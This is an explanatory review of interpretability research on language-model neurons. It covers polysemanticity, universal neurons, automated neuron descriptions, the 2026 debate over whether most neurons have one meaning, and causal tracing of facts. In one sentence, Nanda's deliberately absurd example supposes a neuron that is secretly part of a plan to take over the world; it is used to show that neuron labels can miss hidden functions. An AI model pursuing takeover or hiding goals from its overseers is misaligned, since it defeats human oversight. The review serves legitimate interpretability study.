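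Researchers looked in early layers for neurons that each detect one of 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security". Many neurons distinguished their phrase almost perfectly from phrases that shared only one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, these neurons were highly polysemantic. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but each also responded to many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. These other phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text.

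This resembles the overlapping output channels in Adler and Shavit's theoretical construction. Two-word phrases suit this arrangement because only one can end at any token, so they never interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in about the first quarter of the layers tend to have both large input weights and strongly negative constants. Toy models in superposition show the same combination, but this is only indirect evidence that the early layers contain more superposition than later ones.

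In middle layers, the probes found neurons that seem to represent a single feature of the context, such as French text, US patent documents or code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages that use the word. Setting the French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8% and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, ablating one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model probably has other ways to detect French text.

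Even these neurons do not match human categories exactly. The French neuron also fires on French names in text in other languages, and many of the code neurons do not fire on comments. Gurnee and colleagues consider the context neurons monosemantic (having one meaning), but say this is extremely hard to prove, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

The choice of test data can hide other responses too. One neuron distinguished the titles of scientific papers from random text with a score above 0.95 out of 1, but less than half of the tokens that activated it came from titles. The rest came from section headings. Several neurons that seemed to detect athletes in a particular sport responded to any word connected with that sport, and the "hockey player" neuron also seemed to respond to Canada.

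A feature that needs several neurons may be in superposition, or it may combine simpler features that each have their own neuron. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays soccer". A probe restricted to one of these neurons would do badly and a probe using all three would do well, which is the same pattern as for "social security". Telling the two cases apart requires checking what else each neuron responds to.

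Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but not consistently. Features for programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated, while those for parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little. A larger model may also split a feature into finer ones. For instance, it could have separate neurons for capital letters in abbreviations, in code and in angry messages, with no single neuron that detects capital letters in general.

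### Dead neurons, token detectors and positions

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters and use ReLU. They recorded only whether each activation was positive or zero.

In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons appeared only in the first half of the model and were more common in larger models. Some may respond to patterns too rare to have occurred in the sample. Most current models use smooth activation functions whose output is almost never exactly zero, so dead neurons cannot be counted this way in those models.

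Other neurons in the first half of the network act as token detectors. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when those tokens appeared. The tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. The detectors in each layer mostly responded to different tokens from those in earlier layers, and together the detectors covered more than 10,000 tokens.

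More than 80% of the token detectors had output vectors that pointed away from the tokens they detect. The "weather" neuron, for example, raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather". This makes sense because the residual stream starts out representing the current token and must end up predicting the next one. It also supports the earlier suspicion that some neurons erase information. Geva and colleagues could not have seen this because they had looked only at the tokens whose scores each output vector raises most.

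Some neurons respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of its content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons each fire in their own ranges, and together they cover all 2,048 positions. Their output vectors do not favour any meaningful set of tokens. Voita and colleagues therefore argue that the key-value view describes only some of what MLP layers do.

This account of early layers is quite different from that of the Pythia study, which found many polysemantic neurons there. The difference may be partly because a vocabulary has only tens of thousands of tokens, while the number of possible phrases is vastly larger. If the same early layer contained both dead neurons and highly polysemantic ones, a shortage of neurons could not fully explain why one neuron responds to several unrelated features. The two studies used different models, so they don't show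 whether any one layer contains both.

Small design choices also affect what neurons respond to. Unlike the other OPT models, the one with 350 million parameters rescales the residual stream after each layer instead of before it. It had no dead neurons and did not show the same pattern of specialised neurons.

### Neurons that recur in different models

If a neuron corresponds to a natural feature of language, one might expect a similar neuron to appear when the same model is trained again from a different random start. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this with five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron $i$ in the first copy, they computed the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between its activations and those of every neuron $j$ in another copy, over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest. They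 then calculated

$$\text{excess correlation of neuron } i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(\max_{j}\,\rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_{j}\,\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{\,(m)}\Big)$$

where $m$ runs over the other four copies. The second term, $\bar{\rho}$, is the correlation after a random rotation has mixed the neurons in each layer of the other copy. Subtracting it removes the similarity that would remain if single neurons had no special role.

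Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia 160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The researchers call neurons above 0.5 universal, though they acknowledge that there is no principled threshold.

Universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of detectors for a single feature. Other neurons' activations, before the nonlinearity, typically followed a bell curve. Most universal neurons also had clear interpretations. The most common kind responded to one word or word fragment and was found mainly in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 English letters had a neuron that responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to words beginning with it. Other universal neurons responded to a comma in the previous token, plurals, negation, medical text, or places in Japan.

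The other 99% of neurons could still be meaningful. Two copies could learn the same features but combine them differently, for instance if chance determines which features share a neuron. The layers would then represent the same things, even though no neuron in one copy matched a neuron in the other. Gurnee and colleagues see the result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a model's behaviour.

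The researchers also examined the neurons' output weights. In the second half of the model, more and more neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of such a set become much more common. These suppression neurons fire far more often than usual when the next token does belong to the set. The researchers suggest that many imperfect neurons raise and lower the scores of the same tokens, and together produce a better-calibrated prediction than any of them could alone.

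One neuron in the last layer has unusually large weights, but it seemed to do nothing when its output vector was projected onto the vocabulary. It writes in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. But the model rescales the residual stream before the unembedding, so a large vector in that direction shrinks everything else. This moves the scores of all tokens closer together without changing their order much, which makes the prediction less certain. Another neuron, in the layer before, writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the prediction more certain.

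Other neurons act by changing what attention heads do. An attention head that attends only to the start of the text copies almost nothing, so it is effectively switched off. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that pushes a head in layer 5 towards this state. Neither the neuron's top examples nor its vocabulary projection would have revealed this role.

### Automated descriptions

Reading examples by hand is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read the examples for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps of this method.

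The researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations and the activation at every token, then wrote a short description of the neuron. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only the description and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so perfect predictions would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

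Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a second score, which measures whether the description captures the neuron's effect on the model. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and compares the resulting change in GPT-2's output with the change from fixing the neuron at its average:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in output with predicted activations}}{\text{change in output with the average activation}}$$

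A description no more useful than knowing the neuron's average activation would score 0. This test took too much compute to run on every neuron, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neuron descriptions scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and a weaker model making the predictions, the average score was 0.12. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

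Low scores could mean that the neurons have no short description or that GPT-4 was bad at finding it. Some evidence supports each explanation. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and GPT-4's own scores improved when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on the neuron's responses. However, Lee and colleagues found that a simpler prompt raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 for the weaker GPT-3.5 but only from 0.121 to 0.124 for GPT-4, so the prompt's format was not what limited GPT-4's scores.

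Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could describe well. These directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. This suggests single neurons are often the wrong unit of analysis, but the researchers selected the directions for being easy to describe and did not test whether the model uses them.

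### How accurate are the best descriptions?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested a random sample of 300 from the best of these descriptions, the about 1,700 (0.6% of the total) that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each description, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for other things that made it fire.

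On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fit its description (the precision), and only 50% of the phrases that made it fire fit the description (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The test was harsh in counting any activation above zero, so a description might still be right about a neuron's strong activations and miss only the weak ones.

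A poor description can get a high correlation score. The scoring used ten excerpts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does, so the mistake would go unnoticed about 95% of the time. EleutherAI similarly criticizes this kind of scoring for the features that sparse autoencoders learn, because random text seldom contains the near misses that would show a description to be too broad.

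Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect behaviour as their descriptions imply. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a set of neurons carries the year, replacing their activations with the ones they have when the text says 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than random ones. Neurons whose activations directly tracked the relevant words did much better, and in the first layer the best 20% of them produced 80% of the whole layer's effect. No single neuron could change an answer. A description can therefore be accurate about when a neuron fires and still be little use for controlling the model.

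Some descriptions are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". A description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a formal language, such as a programming language.

Since then, researchers have built describers that propose several hypotheses for each neuron and use an automated score to choose among them. Other describers run experiments. Atkinson and Feucht discuss MAIA, a system for vision models that writes its own test inputs, measures the neuron's response, then designs further tests. This addresses the problem of near misses, because the system can look for them deliberately.

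*NeuronScope* (2026) drops the assumption that each neuron has one description. It generates many broad hypotheses from the top examples, breaks them into simple parts, and groups the parts into separate meanings. It then refines each meaning's description by checking it against the neuron's activations. This suits polysemantic neurons better, but a long enough list of meanings could fit almost any neuron. The number of meanings and how much of the neuron's activity each one explains therefore matter as much as the overall score.

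### An attempt to account for a whole layer

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, tried to classify all 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. He assigned a specific role to 27 of them and described the rest as entangled.

The classification starts from neuron 2123, which fires strongly on 11.3% of tokens, typically where the model is unsure what is happening, such as in the middle of a rare word. Balogh sorted 20 neurons, including this one, into three groups by how often they fire at those moments. He then set each group to zero and measured the change in perplexity:

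| Group | Neurons | Apparent role | Change in perplexity when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in" | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Lower the scores of wrong candidates, repair word fragments | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect the boundaries of clauses and paragraphs | −0.3% |
| All three groups | 20 | | +2.1% |

The core neurons account for 54% of the size of the layer's output at these tokens, but removing them has very little effect, so a neuron's activity is evidently a poor guide to its importance.

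The other seven named neurons each fire on more than three quarters of all tokens, and Balogh interprets them as detectors of different kinds of ordinary text. The number that fire together predicts the layer's effect. On average, the layer raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 when none of them fires and lowers it by 0.020 when all seven do. Balogh concludes that the layer makes predictions worse on predictable text and that skipping it there might improve the model.

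That conclusion is doubtful, because training rewards the logarithm of the correct token's probability, not the probability itself. On this measure, one rise in probability from 1% to 5% offsets about 70 drops from 90% to 88%. A layer that makes the model slightly less confident could therefore lower the average probability of the correct token and still improve the model's predictions overall. When all seven neurons fired, the layer also corrected 7,674 wrong top predictions and made only 3,530 right ones wrong.

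Balogh presents the 27 neurons as a readable "routing program" that determines how the layer treats a token, and argues that the layer's so-called knowledge neurons are part of this program and do not store facts. But he notes that the program describes patterns of activity, not causes. Setting neuron 2123 to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, so the neuron's activity indicates which situation the model is in but does not control what happens next. He found no comparable structure in the other 11 layers, and he has not tested other models or kinds of text.

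Some of the 3,040 remaining neurons may be interpretable individually. Balogh chose the named neurons mainly for when they fire relative to neuron 2123 and to one another, so a neuron with a clear meaning but a different firing pattern would have been left unnamed.

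## Observation: whether most neurons have one main meaning

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons in large models have one main meaning, and that researchers missed this because they used weak tools on poorly designed models. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In that project, 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. He now estimates about 90% for a recent model. Better tools and a looser definition of "one meaning" account for much of the difference, but tests by his colleagues show that short descriptions can now predict many strong activations.

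### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers often cited it as evidence that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron.

Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects V shapes, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases are the best evidence for the new reading, because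 someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not expect it to fire for flames or pool tables.

On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature (Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*). The revised claim is weaker because it allows the neuron to respond more strongly to cats and cars than to other V shapes, whereas a pure V-shape detector should respond about equally to any V.

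*Zoom In* also contained the original example of superposition. A car detector in one layer seemed to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons in the next, and the researchers interpreted this as storing "car" for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. If nothing recovers the signal, the dog neurons are not storing it, and he attributes the connections to ordinary generalization. He knows of no other published circuit with the form that superposition requires.

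He also trained new versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model size and training data the same but made architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. When he varied the model's size over a 300-fold range, a small model might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large model had separate neurons for specific cars, but he did not find small models combining unrelated things. In the toy models of superposition, by contrast, unrelated features have to share neurons when there are too few.

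This is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons was not the main problem in InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store many rare facts. In the toy models, sharing was most common when features were rare, so an image classifier may benefit less from sharing.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then adds related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might consider "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but the intermediate step, "diy", explains why they share a neuron.

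Cammarata and colleagues suggested the idea in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), before Cammarata had watched neurons develop during training. He has since done so, and reports that neurons expand into neighbouring concepts everywhere he has looked. When he retrained the original InceptionV1, he also saw this in its least legible neurons.

Some neurons seem to have several meanings only because the person examining them misses what the examples have in common. In a passage of the essay that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that fired mainly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Once decoded and translated, these turned out to contain "pr" words too. The person reading the examples had missed this because they could not read the code or the language.

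Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions:

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| What shares a neuron | Features that rarely occur together, related or not | Features that the model treats as similar |
| Effect of having fewer neurons | More unrelated meanings per neuron | Broader meanings |
| Meanings during training | Can appear without any link between them | Grow out of earlier ones |
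| If training starts again from a new random state | Different features share neurons | Similar features share neurons again |

A neuron may also respond to unrelated things because of incidental polysemanticity, in which two features happen to start on the same neuron. This can happen even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A model could also show both patterns at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove that superposition is the cause. Superposition can also occur in a network where many neurons seem to have one main meaning. Many neurons in the toy network that computed absolute values would have seemed that way in an audit based on strong activations, even though the network was in superposition.

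### What the audits counted

Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools to check his 2023 result. He estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. The sampling error is only about four percentage points in either direction, and how the auditors decide what counts as one meaning affects the figure much more.

His audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model from Alibaba, counts neuron poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. This matters for gated layers, where activations can be strongly negative. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" when its activation is negative. GPT-2 XL has no gated layers, and its activation function never goes below about −0.17,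 so in practice each of its neurons has only a positive pole.

In the Qwen3-32B audit, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary and reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The percentage is hard to compare with a percentage of neurons because it counts poles. A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative has two meanings but counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles. Even a single pole can cover two situations, because the product of two projections is positive when both are positive and when both are negative.

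Weak activations also make it harder to count a neuron's meanings. Cammarata's examples include a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He finds that including such cases usually adds related meanings and seldom makes the neuron incomprehensible. One seemingly unrelated function of the Titanic neuron turned out to be predicting that the next word is "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. In the sets he has examined more closely, about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations, but these samples are small.

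### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

The three percentages come from different tests:

| Audit | What the researchers counted | What a neuron or pole had to do | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | Have a description that predicts its activations | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | Have one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | Have one main job, possibly with related offshoots | About 90% |

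Because both audits examined GPT-2 XL, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser criterion, or both, not from newer models having cleaner neurons. Only the step from 70% to 90% could reflect a difference between the models, and it also involves a change from neurons to poles. Mowshowitz, who regards the essay as an important update, also says that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

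Whether a neuron counts as having one main function can depend on the criterion. Suppose a neuron's main function accounts for 60% of the variance in its activation, and smaller, unrelated functions account for the rest. A perfect description of the main function would have a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with the real activation. That is below the cut-off of 0.8 that Bills and colleagues used for their best descriptions in 2023, but an auditor who requires only one main function would accept the neuron.

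Better tools can find the kind of meaning GPT-4 missed in 2023, such as that of the "pr" neuron. Researchers could apply the 2023 correlation test to the new tools' descriptions to separate the effect of better tools from that of a looser criterion. Until they do, the 70% is best understood as the share of neurons with a recognisable main meaning, not the share whose activity people can predict.

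### Predicting and simulating activations

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and three others, including Cammarata, 2026), tests descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with gated neurons.

The researchers first checked whether a neuron's weak activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the model came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This range is much broader than the 20 or so top examples that earlier researchers read, so descriptions that cover it are less likely to be artefacts of a few unusual texts.

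However, a 2.9% rise in loss is not negligible. Bian and colleagues found that a model shaped like Llama 3.2 1B had a loss only 6.8% higher than one shaped like Llama 3.2 3B. Removing activations that supply rare facts would also hardly change the average loss.

Tigges and colleagues then examined what each neuron does within the model, not only whether the texts that activate it look similar. They traced which earlier neurons caused each neuron to fire and how later components used its output, then clustered these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with far more causal influence than the others. Some had several modes, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

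AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each one. In the detection test, one of several evaluations of these descriptions, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages where the neuron fired from random text.

Random text makes this test fairly easy because it contains few near misses. The practical value of 95% also depends on how often the neuron fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge misses 5% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so only about 16% of its flags would be correct.

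The simulation test is more demanding. A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token where it was strongly active, and the researchers put these estimates in place of the real values. The score was

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{damage from ablation that the simulated activations undo}}{\text{the most damage that could be undone in this test}}$$

and it came to 73%. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the neurons do for the model, though 73% of the restorable damage is not 73% of the neuron's behaviour, since the test covers only strong activations.

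In a third test, the descriptions helped a model write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the descriptions named only accidental features of the top examples. But success shows only that the described pattern activates the neuron, and gives little evidence about whether other patterns do too.

### Objections and replies

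Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (IBTimes UK). Cammarata replies in the essay that the exact percentage matters less than why meanings share a neuron. He argues that if the meanings are related, researchers can study the neuron directly, without training a second model to separate them. He also suggests that when researchers call a neuron polysemantic, they often just haven't found a good explanation for it yet.

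That last suggestion is true of the "pr" neuron, but it doesn't work as a general answer to Nanda, because no counterexample is possible if every unexplained neuron might have an explanation that nobody has found. Counting modes is a better answer because it depends on connections inside the model and less on whether a person can think of a common theme.

Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Their "John" neuron contributes to answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs cover two unrelated subjects, but its output has a single function. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention "John". The 1% figure does not directly support the 90% estimate,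 though, because a neuron could add one concept at a time and still serve different purposes in different texts.

A high score on a description test does not show that a neuron has only one meaning. *DUNE* (2026) examines three neurons in a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, one of which responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose despite a description score of 0.93. The paper's method divided this neuron into 24 subunits, several of which had more specific patterns. But a method that splits neurons can always produce narrower units, even from a neuron with one clear meaning. For example, it could divide a "car" neuron into subunits for sports cars and lorries.

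Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford, objects that many examples do not replace rigorous evaluation. He helped write the 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which found many errors in even GPT-4's best descriptions of neurons. Tigges and colleagues partly answer this objection with systematic tests, but they cover only one model.

The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models. Tigges and colleagues had kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and left the shared expert, which every token uses, untouched. The model therefore kept 7.8% of the neurons in its chosen experts, but about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

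Ordinary dense models needed a larger share of their neurons. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of them on each token and the largest 21.5%. The share fell with size in all four dense families, which fits Cammarata's view that larger models have narrower neurons. But the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 in Gemma 3. In two mixtures of experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. The group has not checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire used. It plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim directly.

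Other critics accept that many neurons may have a main meaning but question how much follows from it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argues that researchers still have to connect neurons into circuits, and Head Topics attributes a similar argument to Nanda. Cammarata largely agrees that connections matter. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he describes a neuron's job as controlling which signals pass through a region of the network. He expects circuits to become easier to understand as researchers label more neurons, because explaining one neuron limits the possible explanations for its neighbours. So far this is mostly a forecast. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found small groups of neurons that explain part of the computation for about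 10% of prompts.

Nanda also warns that researchers may understand some of what neurons do without understanding all of it. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks (Hindustan Times). Cammarata himself treats the meaning of combinations as an open question. On one token, 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Most of these pairs presumably have no special meaning, but labels for single neurons cannot show which ones do.

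*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* gives some practical evidence on how much the labels leave out. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### One broad concept or several joined by a story

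The main difficulty is telling whether a neuron has one meaning or an observer has read one into it. In an invented example from Hyperdimensional, a neuron fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and someone realises that Italy produces them all. "Made in Italy" could be the neuron's concept, or it could be a story the observer made up to connect an arbitrary list, since most lists have something in common.

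New cases can tell these possibilities apart, provided that the researcher fixes the description before looking at them. If the concept is right, the neuron should fire on Italian violins, which resemble nothing on the list, and stay silent for Japanese sports cars. If the list is right, it should do the opposite. A simple measure is

$$\Delta = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{fits the concept, unlike the known examples}) - P(\text{fires} \mid \text{like the known examples, does not fit the concept})$$

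which is close to 1 for a single broad concept and close to −1 for a list. The cat-and-car neuron's response to V-shaped flames counts towards the first term, and a test with rounded cars and round-faced cats would supply the second. For the Colorado neuron with a tornado mode, one could propose a link through weather or through the shared ending "-ado". The weather account predicts that the neuron fires on "hailstorm", and the spelling account predicts that it fires on "avocado".

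An audit also needs to measure how often its judges invent a link. Researchers could mix the top examples of two unrelated neurons, present them as the examples of a single neuron, and ask for its main meaning. Suppose the judges find one for a fraction $f$ of these artificial mixtures, and always recognise a neuron that really has one meaning. If they report a share $r$ of clean neurons, the true share is

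$$t = \frac{r - f}{1 - f}$$

With $r$ = 90%, the true share would be 80% if the judges accepted half of the artificial mixtures, and 50% if they accepted four fifths of them.

When a neuron does mix several concepts, they might share it because they are similar or because the packing is arbitrary. Retraining the model from different random starts would help to identify the cause. If similarity is the cause, "cat face" and "car front" should share a neuron in many copies, whereas arbitrary packing should put them together no more often than chance. Gurnee and colleagues found close matches for only 1% to 4% of neurons in different copies of small language models, which seems to favour arbitrary packing. But similarity could also produce few matches if the copies divided the same range of related concepts at different points, so the test should also compare which concepts share a neuron.

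A more controlled approach starts with features that researchers already know. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes an MLP layer whose 8,192 sparsely active neurons learned their features from ordinary text. A dense layer with 1,024 neurons was trained to imitate it, and does so closely, with a normalised error of 0.078. Because the dense layer has fewer neurons, researchers can check which of the original neurons each dense neuron combines. Combinations of similar neurons would suggest that dense neurons represent broad concepts, while combinations of unrelated neurons that rarely fire together would suggest superposition.

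## Intervention: where facts are stored and retrieved

When a language model recalls a fact, it relies heavily on its early and middle MLP layers, mainly at the last token of the subject's name. Experiments that restore or remove these layers' outputs show this in several models. It is less clear that the facts are stored there, because researchers can overwrite a fact by editing a layer that seems to play little part in recalling it, and attention layers also appear to hold some facts. Researchers who tried to explain one kind of fact lookup at the level of individual neurons narrowed it down to five MLP layers but could not explain how those layers work.

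### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which measures which parts of a model carry the information it needs to recall a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the method has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and save all of its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
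3. Repeat the second run with the same noise, but put back a saved activation, such as an MLP layer's output at the last token of "Space Needle". Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, according to Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* Two differences summarise the result:

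$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}$$

Meng and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the whole residual stream at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. These last two figures come from restoring several neighbouring layers at once, because a single layer's output has little effect. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, just before the answer.

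To test whether MLP outputs only pass on a fact that earlier layers had already retrieved, the researchers restored the residual stream in a low layer but held the later MLP outputs at the same token at their noisy values. The restored stream then lost its effect, so the middle MLP layers must do something necessary with it. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values caused no similar loss.

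Tracing still cannot distinguish recalling a fact from recognising a name. The noise hides the subject, so restoring any activation that identifies the Space Needle could help the model recover "Seattle". Restoring the original token vectors would recover the answer completely, even if those vectors contained no information about Seattle.

### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Meng and colleagues then changed facts by editing weights, using a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the output matrix of one MLP layer, $W_{\text{out}}$, as a memory that maps keys to values. Each key is the whole vector of neuron activations, whereas in the earlier key-value view each neuron has its own key.

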